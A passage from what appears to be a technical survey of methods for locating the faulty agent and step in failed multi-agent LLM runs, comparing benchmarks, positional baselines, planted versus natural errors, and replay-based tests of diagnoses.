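Here d is the distance in steps between the model's answer and the label. A diagnosis in the wrong format receives no reward. The second term gives partial credit for near misses, 0.61 of the full amount at a distance of one step and 0.14 at two. This lets the model learn before it can identify the exact step. Once trained, the model reads only the trace, without rerunning anything.

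When the model was not given the right answers on Who&When, training raised its step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short traces and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One traces. Its agent accuracy rose from 60.3% to 63.7% and from 39.5% to 63.8%, respectively. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower step accuracy than the trained model, at 25.9% on the short traces and 6.9% on the Magentic-One traces. The trained model's step accuracy was close to Claude Sonnet 4's, 1.7 points higher on the Magentic-One traces and 1.5 points lower on the short ones.

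Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave the model's diagnoses to three existing agent teams, MetaGPT, MaAS and OWL Workforce. After a failure, the team received the diagnosis as written advice and tried again, for up to three rounds. Performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2%, depending on the team and the tasks. Advice that GPT-4.1 wrote using two older methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, did worse, and in one setting CRITIC lowered accuracy by 5.5%. All three methods allowed the same number of retries, so retrying alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Retrying may still account for part of the 4.8 to 14.2% gain, because the experiment didn't include teams that retried without advice. The advice was added to the next attempt but didn't change the teams' prompts or tools.

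Training helps most on failures that resemble the training data. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) built a far smaller tracer, with fewer than ten million parameters. It represents a run as two networks, one of steps and one of agents, and passes information between them. When trained and tested on an extended version of the AgenTracer data, it found 63.3% of the faulty steps. On Who&When, without further training, it found 20.1%. Jiang and colleagues also ran the AgenTracer model on Who&When, where it found 50.0% of the faulty agents and 26.6% of the faulty steps. Both results are lower than the figures from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which work out to about 64% and 32% over the same 184 runs.

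A tracer that is weak on its own can still be useful to a judge. When Jiang and colleagues added their tracer's probabilities to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, about twice what either achieved alone. The tracer and the judge must make different mistakes for that to happen. A numbered list of suspect steps may also prevent some of the miscounting described above.

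### Following an error from agent to agent

Spectrum analysis can't separate a cause from its consequences because it ignores how one step feeds the next. Several methods from 2026 reconstruct these connections. The basic test, as *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) formulates it, is to check the inputs to a suspicious step. If they were sound and the step's output was wrong, the error began there. If an earlier step explains the problem, the search moves back to that step.

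*DeFA* applies this idea in four stages:

1. It builds a graph of which steps used which earlier steps. Some links follow from the format of the log, such as a tool request and its result. A language model adds the rest, for example where a calculation takes a number from an earlier page.
2. The model goes through the trace with this graph and lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task. It reads a long trace in segments, each in full and alongside summaries of the others.
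3. For each suspect, the model traces where the problem came from and whether later steps adopted it, made it worse or corrected it. The result is a second, smaller graph that covers only the failure.
4. A final judgment compares the steps in the smaller graph and picks one.

In one Who&When run, the team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent fetched a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered "five" at step 19. The correct count was six. The smaller graph links the three steps in a chain, 12 → 16 → 19. The table at step 12 contains the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the browsing agent didn't cause the error. The assistant overlooked the film, which makes step 16 the decisive step, and the human annotators had reached the same conclusion.

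With GLM-5.2, *DeFA* correctly identified the faulty agent in 72.3% of the 184 runs and the faulty step in 52.7%. The best of seven other methods using the same model found the step in 43.5%. *DeFA*'s advantage comes from the links between suspects and the explanations attached to them. When the researchers removed these but kept the suspects and their full text, step accuracy fell to 40.2%. The annotated step was among the suspects in 83.2% of runs, and the final judgment picked it in a little under two-thirds of those runs.

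Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue in *BLADE* that knowing where information came from is less important than knowing how the next agent used it. Their method also starts by linking steps. For each step, it then takes at most two likely sources and classifies how the step treated them. The step may have used its source faithfully, committed what they call a breach, or passed on or repaired an error that was already there. Breaches include misreading the source, accepting a claim without checking it and applying information that doesn't fit the task. The final judgment is based on both the whole trace and these findings, and it can still choose a step that no finding mentions.

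In one example, a program correctly reports that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the error. All of these agents state something false, but only the one that misread the result commits a breach.

Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, using one model, Jev, which chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Across five sets of runs, BLADE found an average of 57.6% of the faulty steps, and the all-at-once judge found 52.0%. They also varied the evidence given to the final judgment. The following table gives the share of faulty steps found on the two parts of Who&When.

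| Evidence given to the final judgment | Short traces | Magentic-One traces |
|---|---|---|
| The trace only | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| Trace and links between steps | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| Trace, with links and findings shuffled among steps | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Trace, links and findings | 54.0% | 31.0% |

The links alone add little, and shuffled evidence does about as well, so the gain seems to come from the findings about particular handoffs. The differences are small, though. On the Magentic-One traces, the full gain, from 24.1% to 31.0%, is four runs out of 58. The findings were also much more informative about planted errors than natural ones. In the Magentic-One runs of Who&When Pro, where researchers had injected the error, a step with a breach was the decisive step 59.5% of the time. In the natural failures of Who&When, a step with a breach was decisive 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for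 a step without one.

The headphones run would be a hard case for such an audit, because every agent after the router faithfully uses what it receives. An audit could catch the error only if the trace shows that the page is out of date. Using the page would then count as applying information that doesn't fit the task.

A team may also fail by repeating a fruitless search until it runs out of steps, which leaves no single wrong fact to follow along a chain. Liao and colleagues therefore look for loops separately, and treat the earliest step that started or sustained each loop as a suspect. Without the loop check, their method's step accuracy on the short traces dropped from 50.0% to 33.3%. Some of that drop may have come from considering fewer suspects, because removing the check also cut the maximum number from four to two.

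The next table pools the two parts of Who&When, weighting each by its number of runs. It lists two results from Bakish and colleagues, one for their plain judge and one for a method in which a model draws a graph of the trace and then inspects it link by link.

| Method | Model | Agents found | Steps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| All-at-once judge (2025) | GPT-4o | 51.9% | 10.4% |
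| All-at-once judge (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 61.7% | 38.8% |
| FAMAS, with 20 reruns | Qwen2.5-72B | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 63.8% | 32.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| BLADE | Jev | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Graph of the trace (Bakish and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 47.0% |
| *DeFA* | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

All of these rates measure agreement with Who&When's labels, which have problems of their own. The rows also differ in both method and model, so the order near the bottom means little, and comparing rows that share a model is safer. With GPT-4o, tracing the error raised the share of annotated steps found from about one in ten to more than four in ten. With Opus 5, which does far better with a raw trace, the graph added about eight percentage points. Long traces are still difficult for every method. In runs of 33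 to 130 steps, *DeFA* found the annotated step only 17.2% of the time, the best result among the eight methods in its comparison.

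## What localization scores measure

A localization score is the share of failed runs in which a method's answer matches the benchmark's label. The same score can reflect a lot of diagnostic skill or almost none, depending on how much of the run the method had access to and how easy the label was to guess.

### How much of the run is visible

Most benchmarks record only what each agent wrote. TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, also records what each agent read, along with the prompts, tools and design of the whole system. Of its 220 failed runs, 91 come from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose modules are scored as separate agents. When the annotators first worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the faulty agent and 0.64 on the faulty step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0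 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The best method that only read the traces was an agent that could search them and look up particular fields. It found 65.9% of the responsible agents and 30.3% of the decisive steps. An all-at-once judge did nearly as well, with 62.2% and 28.1%. Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record from the searching agent:

| What the method could see | Agents found | Steps found |
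|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Hiding both the inputs and the configuration lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for agents and 13 for steps. The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement in step accuracy, is relative to the lower score of 17%. In the shop, a trace without inputs or configuration would show that the router chose the archive but not the rule that led to that choice.

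Some later papers remove this information. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) discards the inputs from TraceElephant's traces to match Who&When's format. Its TraceElephant scores are therefore based on less evidence than those of Chen and colleagues, although the benchmark has the same name.

Chen and colleagues also let a method check its guess by rerunning the system from the suspect step. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. All of these tests gave the method the correct answer to the task, which a team usually doesn't have in practice. Without the answer, the searching agent identified the faulty agent in 59.1% of runs and the faulty step in 26.1%, and rerunning raised these to 60.6% and 27.6%.

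### Guessing without reading

A step accuracy of 30% is only impressive if a method that ignores the run would do much worse. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well such a method does. Most of their agent runs come from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and passes if the database is correct at the end. The agents often failed by handing the customer over to a human without making the change the task required.

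Naagarajan and Streif used replay to label the decisive step. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still lead to the right final state, and they labeled the first change after which this was no longer possible. This is close to TraceElephant's definition, except that a program can check it, because the same actions always have the same effect on the database. When an agent merely gives up, no step meets this definition, since the correct actions would have worked until the end. In those cases, Naagarajan and Streif labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end of the run.

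As a result, a rule that always names the last step does very well on these failures without reading anything. It was right for 96% of the retail failures and 88% of the airline failures of a small Llama model, and for 67% of the airline failures of a larger one. Naagarajan and Streif's method, which picks the step where the model's internal activations are most unusual, scored 12%, 53% and 31% respectively. Some runs were too short to test localization well, since the agent took only one step in 14 of the small model's 34 airline failures.

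GPT-4o, as a judge, also did worse than the last-step rule, mostly because it looked for an early root cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-24B, that the right answer for an agent that had merely stopped was the point where it gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the small model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's. Low scores such as GPT-4o's can therefore come partly from the judge and the annotators defining the fault differently.

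Failures without a verifiable decisive step were common. In a larger set of 596 τ-bench failures, replay verified a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail. In other tests, it ranged from none of 30 airline failures by Mistral-24B to 87.4% of 199 telecom support failures by GPT-4.1. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% or 52.4%, depending on what counted as recoverable.

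When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a verified step, guessing by position no longer had a clear advantage over random guessing. The best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Random guessing scored that high because the runs were short. The sample was also small, with only 38 runs.

Their correction compares each method with three rules that always name the first, the middle or the last step. They choose the best rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that the rule gets no advantage from having seen the labels. The method's score is then its lead over that rule:

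positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

On the 126 short traces in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 20 times, or 15.9%. RAFFLES, a published attribution method, is right 65 times, or 51.6%, so its lift is 51.6 − 15.9 = 35.7 points. Naagarajan and Streif's own method had a slightly higher raw score, 53%, on the small model's airline runs, but always naming the last step scores 88% there, so the lift is −35 points. A method with negative lift may still have used what happened in the run, but its score is no evidence of skill.

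Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When, including results from two other methods, CORRECT and CHIEF. A result passes if the 95% confidence interval for its lift is entirely above zero.

| Method | Traces | Step accuracy | Lift in points | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the right answer | Short | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
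| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Short | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best judge in the original Who&When paper | Short | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Magentic-One | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best judge in the original Who&When paper | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

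Only RAFFLES passes on both kinds of trace. The three rules are also fairly easy to beat. Always naming the second step is right for 26.0% of the short traces, which is slightly better than the best judge in the original paper but well behind RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT. On the Magentic-One traces, always naming the best fixed step is right 13.4% of the time. Together, these two rules would find the faulty step in about 22% of Who&When's 184 runs. DeFA's 52.7% is about 31 points higher than that, and FAMAS's 29.4% is about 7 points higher.

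A method can also get the agent right by guessing. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures from five sources and compared six methods. The paper's own method identified the responsible role in 51.1% of the runs. Always blaming the role most often responsible in each source would have been right in 40.3%, although this rule relies on knowing how often each role was at fault. The other five methods scored well below the rule, between 19.0% and 27.5%. In the shop, always blaming the router would be right for at least 18 of the 30 failures, or 60%, which is about what the searching agent achieved on TraceElephant without the answers.

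Some scoring formulas reward blaming every agent, even though an editor that acted on that answer would have to rewrite the whole team. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined Aegis, a benchmark that asks for every faulty agent in a conversation. On micro-F1, which gives partial credit when an answer mixes right and wrong names, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

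### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid many arguments over labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* does this in 12,326 runs, which are based on tasks from 26 benchmarks and involve text, images and video. According to Xu and Gao, its pipeline replays the start of a successful run, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that produces an error at the next step, and then lets the run continue. The benchmark keeps a trace only if the error turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026).

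The label gives the agent, the step and the kind of error. The dataset card for *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 kinds, such as hallucination, a wrong tool parameter, stopping too early and relying too much on other agents.

Strong models find many of these errors but miss many others. Xu and Gao tested three models on 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games about household tasks. GPT-4.1 found the step with the planted error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. On the benchmark's video runs, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.8% across two agent systems, below the 63.3% from always guessing the final step. Some trained systems may do much better. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests its models only on the multi-agent text runs, because attribution on the single-agent runs is "nearly saturated".

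A method can score almost perfectly on these runs without diagnosing the error. Xu and Gao trained a basic classifier that scores each step from its words alone, without the task or any other step as input. It found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent system, smolagents. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. A person would normally find the mistake by comparing the two steps, which the classifier can't do. Its largest weights are on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The wording may carry traces of the injection, or the faulty step may state its mistake plainly, but Xu and Gao couldn't tell which.

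ALFAgent's runs also contain an accidental marker of where the error is. The steps after the planted error have no recorded reasoning, so picking the last step with any reasoning is correct in 310 of 311 runs. Two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning with plausible text and left the error where it was, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, whereas GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. The scores of just under 60% from models without this training therefore seem more trustworthy than the nearly perfect ones.

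AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, allows a more direct comparison because it contains both planted and natural failures. Methods process each run turn by turn and must raise an alarm at the first faulty turn. In the table, the word classifier takes only the current turn as input, and the activation classifier uses the internal states of a small language model.

| Failures | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 | Activation classifier | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
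|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 planted errors | 65.7% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 63.9% |
| 55 natural failures | 20.0% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but they do well on different kinds of failures. The activation classifier has the best total only because two-thirds of the failures are planted. If less than 63% were planted, DeepSeek V4 Pro would come first. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures are planted and most tool-use failures are natural. *RecordRoute* (2026), which trains a model to pick out the faulty record in a trace, handles this problem by testing localization on natural failures and using planted ones only to analyze the parts of its method.

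### What planting gains and loses

Researchers who plant an error know what they changed and that the agent had succeeded from the same point without the error. They have no such comparison for natural failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) argues that Who&When's annotators typically marked the first step that looked like a mistake, even though a capable agent might have corrected it later. The paper's own dataset uses planted errors that caused failure, and people checked each trace by hand.

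Labels for long natural runs are particularly uncertain. When two annotators independently labeled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. The experts in *MP-Bench* disagreed similarly.

Planted labels aren't completely certain either. An agent that resumes from the middle of a successful run might fail by chance even without the added error. *DeFA* also notes that some traces in *Who&When Pro* have several acceptable answers.

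The main loss is realism, partly because the traces are short. Zhang, Feng and colleagues count an average of 7.5 steps per trace in *Who&When Pro* and 156.3 in *LongRCA Bench*, although the two benchmarks divide runs into steps differently. Longer natural failures seem to be much harder to locate. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found 30.4 to 36.4% of the faulty steps in Who&When but only 2.8 to 13.2% in *LongRCA Bench*, where Zhang, Feng and colleagues' new method for long traces found 24.1%. The tasks differ too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

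Natural runs also often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif looked at TRAIL, a set of 143 real agent traces in which people had marked every error. They found more than one error in 81.1% of the traces, and an average of four. A localizer has to work out which of these mattered. In a planted failure, everything before the error comes from a run that succeeded, so there should be fewer other errors to rule out.

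Keeping only the errors that cause failure narrows the sample further. *VERSE* (2026), a system that rewrites the software around an agent, planted 3,868 faults in runs that had succeeded, and 1,382 of them made the run fail. A benchmark of planted failures leaves out the faults that didn't change the outcome, so it can't test whether a localizer would blame a harmless mistake.

### What a score can tell a team before it edits itself

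The most important difference for an editor may be that the error in *Who&When Pro* is temporary. The added instruction affects one step, and the agent had already succeeded at the same task with its ordinary prompt and tools, so the error calls for no lasting edit. The shop's routing rule, by contrast, is a lasting fault. A method could therefore find every planted error and still be unable to tell which failures call for a change to the team.

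The test in *VERSE* is closer to an editor's task, because the diagnosing model has to identify which layer of the agent's software contains the fault. Its first choice was right in 62.0% of 1,354 planted failures. In a separate test, 45% of the diagnoses had a stated confidence above 0.85, and 95% of those were right. An editor could act on those diagnoses and look for more evidence about the others. But these faults were also planted, and diagnoses with the same stated confidence might be less reliable for natural faults.

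A team that edits itself can usually read its own prompts but doesn't know the right answers to its tasks. The scores above that best match this situation are the 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps on TraceElephant. At those rates, about two in five diagnoses would blame the wrong agent, and about three in four would name a different step than the annotators did.

Diagnosing many failures and counting the verdicts may help, depending on how the method's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a method that identifies the right agent 59% of the time diagnoses the shop's 18 routing failures. If it does as well on these as on average, it will blame the router for about 11, enough for a majority. But a method can also average 59% by finding some faults every time and missing others every time. If it always blames the agent that wrote the visible error, it will blame the writer for all 18, and diagnosing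 more failures of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The team could instead have people label some of its own failures and check whether the method does better than always naming the same agent or the same step. A few dozen failures could confirm only a large advantage. Even with the 58 Magentic-One traces, Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rule out that AgenTracer's 8.6-point lead was due to chance.

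## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

An editor that only reads a trace has to predict how the run would have gone if one step had been different. With replay, the team carries out the changed run. In the shop, a developer could restore the headphones run to the moment before the router chose the archive, make it choose the current policies instead, and let the searcher, writer and checker continue as usual. If the reply then gives the 30-day limit, the router's choice probably mattered.

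The system could still have produced a single good reply by chance, so the test needs a control in which the router chooses the archive again and the other agents continue from there.

### Replay with a control

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a suspect step and write a replacement for its action.
2. Restore the run to the state just before that step, including the messages, files and databases.
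3. Carry out the replacement and let the same agents continue to the end. Repeat this several times.
4. Restore the same state, carry out the original action, and let the agents continue the same number of times.
5. Compare the two success rates.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to score diagnoses. With k continuations of each kind, their score in percentage points is

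causal repair = 100 × (successes after the replacement / k − successes after the original action / k)

They set k to 5. If 4 of the 5 changed continuations succeed and 1 of the 5 controls does, the score is 100 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +60 points. This score estimates what Liao and Liang call the net gain of a correction. Subtracting the control success rate removes the effect of chance recovery and any benefit from restarting alone.

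The failures come from a simulated online retailer, where a single agent handles refunds, recalls and stock. In one of them, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, sent an email at step 43 that lacked required information, and declared the task finished at step 44. Thirteen models each read the run and proposed one replacement action:

| Proposed by | Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes in control | Causal repair |
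|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Two models | Step 43: send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Two models | Step 34: look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| One model | Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| One model | Step 42: issue a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The control differs from step to step. After the original refund at step 42, the agent usually wrote an acceptable email by itself, so the larger refund caused the failure of a run that had a fair chance of recovering. The difference between +60 and +80 means little because, with only five continuations, one lucky result moves the score by 20 points.

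### Retries and targeted changes

Many repair methods run the whole task again, with or without advice. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues tested whether such retries correct a failure or just produce a new outcome by chance. They gave 200 web tasks to teams built in the agent frameworks AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and these runs produced the 536 annotated failures described earlier.

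The logging system SymTrace restarts the team of agents but answers each model or tool request with the recorded response, so the agents retrace the original run up to the step that the annotators marked. From there, everything runs live. If a request differs from the record, the replay stops. SymTrace raised the share of attempts that reproduced the same failure from 67.97% with plain reruns to 80.78%.

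The retraced steps matched the record in all 1,608 attempts, so the remaining variation came from the live part or from the AI judge that compared the failures. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests. In 71% of the replays, SymTrace held only two or three recorded steps fixed. Its advantage over a plain rerun was about 10 points in those replays and about 26 points in replays that held nine or more fixed.

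A run can avoid its original failure and still fail in a new way. Restarting the task repaired only 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Asking the team to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and adding general criticism repaired 3.73%. Successful tasks could also fail by chance when rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, with 39 tasks failing at least once.

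SymTrace first uses fixed rules to flag steps with visible symptoms, such as a repeated search, a broken task requirement or an unresolved error. A language model then confirms or rejects each flag. SymTrace restores the run at the first step that scores high enough and asks the agent to reconsider its decision in light of the evidence. This single intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for intervening at a random step and 1.31% for intervening at the last step.

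These comparisons suggest that resuming partway through a run isn't enough. But when the agent resumed from a random step or the last step, it got only a general instruction to check its work, so the gain could come from finding the right step, describing the problem, or both. Luan and colleagues didn't replay the flagged steps without the new instruction, so some of the 20.15% is probably chance recovery, which ReplayRCA would have subtracted.

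Comparing one intervention with three retries understates how many model calls the targeted method used. It used 1,328 recorded calls in total, compared with 1,021 for the plain retries, but it still made more than twice as many repairs per call. The counts are probably incomplete, since they come to less than one call per retry. All the teams ran on one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and all the tasks involved the web, so the rates might differ for other models or kinds of work.

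### How often models find a change that works

To separate the effect of diagnosis from luck, Canale and Soulis selected failures that an agent would rarely recover from by itself. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and succeeded at most once in five tries when it resumed at its first irreversible action, such as a refund. This left 62 systematic failures, with an average length of 66 steps.

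Even so, the agent sometimes recovered by chance. It succeeded 27.7% of the time when it resumed at a randomly chosen step and repeated its original action there. An early restart leaves many later decisions that the agent can make differently. Without a control, those successes could have been credited to the diagnosing model.

The 13 models were given each failed run and the fact that it had failed, and could replace one action. They couldn't pass advice to the agent, because the system discarded free-text reasons and summaries and shortened other text. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. The ranking is uncertain because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also depends on the settings, since the Claude models ran below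 their highest reasoning effort and Haiku gained 15.2 points when the researchers raised its effort.

Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. One replacement action may not be enough when a run contains several mistakes. The models' average score was +13.4 on the 13 failures with at least three kinds of mistake in the final result, compared with +42.9 across all 62.

A model can agree with others about where a run went wrong and still fail to repair it. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across all the models, the correlation between the agreement and causal repair rankings was 0.43.

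Canale and Soulis also tested always choosing the last step, a shortcut that can earn a high score on label-based benchmarks. When they made GPT-6.1 Sol do this but let it choose the replacement action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. But the last step is sometimes the right choice. When models chose it without being forced to, their replacements succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because the agent had left out a single action at the end.

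Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice under the same conditions and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its overall score changed by only 3.5 points, but its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average. An editor that acts on one diagnosis of one failure is therefore relying on a much less consistent result than the overall scores suggest.

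The results may not carry over to agent teams. All the runs came from single agents in one simulated business, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Confirming or rejecting a suspect

Other methods use replay to test their own diagnoses. DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, first splits a failed run into attempts at the task, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan. A language model picks a suspect step in each attempt and rewrites the lead agent's plan or instructions there. DoVer then resumes the run from a saved state three times.

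DoVer confirms the suspicion if at least two of the three continuations succeed. If fewer succeed, it checks whether the agents followed the new instruction in at least two of the three. If they did but came no more than 20% closer to a solution, it rejects the suspicion. If they made more progress than that, it counts the suspicion as partly confirmed. All other cases are inconclusive.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Magentic-One using GPT-4o. The continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on tasks from Who&When and 27.5% of the time on a set of easier questions. In a different team of agents that solved math problems, the rate was 49.0%. Of the 234 interventions on Magentic-One, 49 confirmed the diagnosis, 16 partly confirmed it, 46 refuted it and 123 were inconclusive.

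Inconclusive results were common because the agents often couldn't do what the new instruction asked. In one run, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but could scroll only one page at a time, so the diagnosis might still have been correct. A rejected diagnosis can also be partly right, since DoVer tests a step together with one particular correction. In another run, the model diagnosed a failure to find a file and told the browsing agent to open it. The agent had already opened the file, so following the instruction changed nothing. That was good evidence against the stated diagnosis, but a different change at the same step might have helped.

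Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step of a single agent's run except the last. A model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the method counts the step as responsible if at least one of them leads to success:

responsibility = 1 if any of the 3 corrected runs succeeds, otherwise 0

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, on tasks in mathematics, programming, web research and medical research. The total is approximate because the paper reports 523 passes and 488 failures for programming, which add up to more than its 947 tasks. Only the 201 programming repairs were tested by running code. For the other 354, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. When people checked samples of the web and medical repairs, they agreed with 90.9% and 86.2% of the clear cases, respectively.

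Neither DoVer nor CausalFlow replays the original step as a control, so both can confirm a diagnosis by chance. The next table shows how often that would happen if a correction made no difference and each continuation had the same independent chance of succeeding.

| Chance of success without the correction | CausalFlow's rule: one success in three | DoVer's rule: two successes in three |
|---|---|---|
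| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |

DoVer's rule is much stricter, and its failed web tasks probably seldom succeeded by chance when replayed. In one of the sets, two methods that gave the team feedback only after its final answer rescued none of the 26 failed tasks. The math result is harder to interpret because Ma and colleagues ran each problem once and kept the failures, which could include problems the team would normally solve. CausalFlow runs its lenient test on many steps, so it has many opportunities to label a step responsible by chance.

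Causal Agent Replay, by Shah, has the same agent make the decision at a step again, with unchanged instructions and no initial correction, and measures how often the run then succeeds. This shows how much the outcome depended on that decision, but redoing one step also means rerunning every later step.

Suppose the shop has a greeter that writes an opening line before the router acts, and the router ignores its archive rule one time in four. Redoing either the greeting or the router's step rescues a quarter of the continuations, because the router chooses again in both cases. Redoing the searcher's step rescues none, because the router has already chosen the archive. To avoid blaming the greeting, Shah blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is the router's. This rule resembles TraceElephant's search for the last chance to save a run.

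The method misses faults that occur every time. If the router always obeys its rule, redoing its decision always leads back to the archive, and no step appears to matter. Shah's software can also force an agent to take a particular action, which would expose the problem if someone already suspected the router.

So far, the evidence for Causal Agent Replay comes from simulated runs with known causes. It divided responsibility in the two-error run described earlier and identified the decisive middle step of a three-step run. Shah hasn't tested how accurately it finds the causes of real agents' failures.

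### From a rescued run to its cause

If a correction succeeds in every continuation and the original action fails in every control, there is strong evidence that changing the action at that point improved the outcome, given what had already happened and how the agents behaved afterwards. The failure may still have begun elsewhere, because correcting a later step can compensate for an earlier fault.

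In the headphones run, a developer could keep the router's choice and replace the searcher's action with one that opens the current policy page. The writer would then give the right deadline, and the checker would approve it. The searcher would score as high as the router, even though it had only followed the router's directions. An editor that tested only the searcher might rewrite the wrong prompt.

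Canale and Soulis accept this ambiguity. They describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or entering the right refund would repair the run, so their score gives credit for either answer. Of the models' 792 valid answers, 419 made the agent read something it had skipped, with an average score of +41.1. The other 373 redid the faulty action directly and averaged +46.5. The score therefore did not particularly reward finding the origin of a failure.

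As with AgenTracer's labels, a replacement can supply knowledge the team didn't have. CausalFlow shows the correcting model the right answer and tells it not to use the answer directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the success rate of the proposed corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the web research tasks, in a test of 21 failed runs. The rate fell by 6 points on the medical tasks, hardly changed in mathematics and rose by 6 points in programming. If a correction works because it contains the answer, its success is little evidence of which agent made the mistake.

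Sometimes the evaluator accepts a run that has the same problem as before. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original team failed because the web pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather records. A plain retry also lacked the records but produced an answer of 30% from general knowledge, which happened to be right. A replay test that relied on the evaluator alone would have counted this as a repair.

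If replacing a step doesn't make the run succeed, that is weak evidence that the step was sound. The run may need two corrections at once, as in the case of the wrong deadline and the wrong address.

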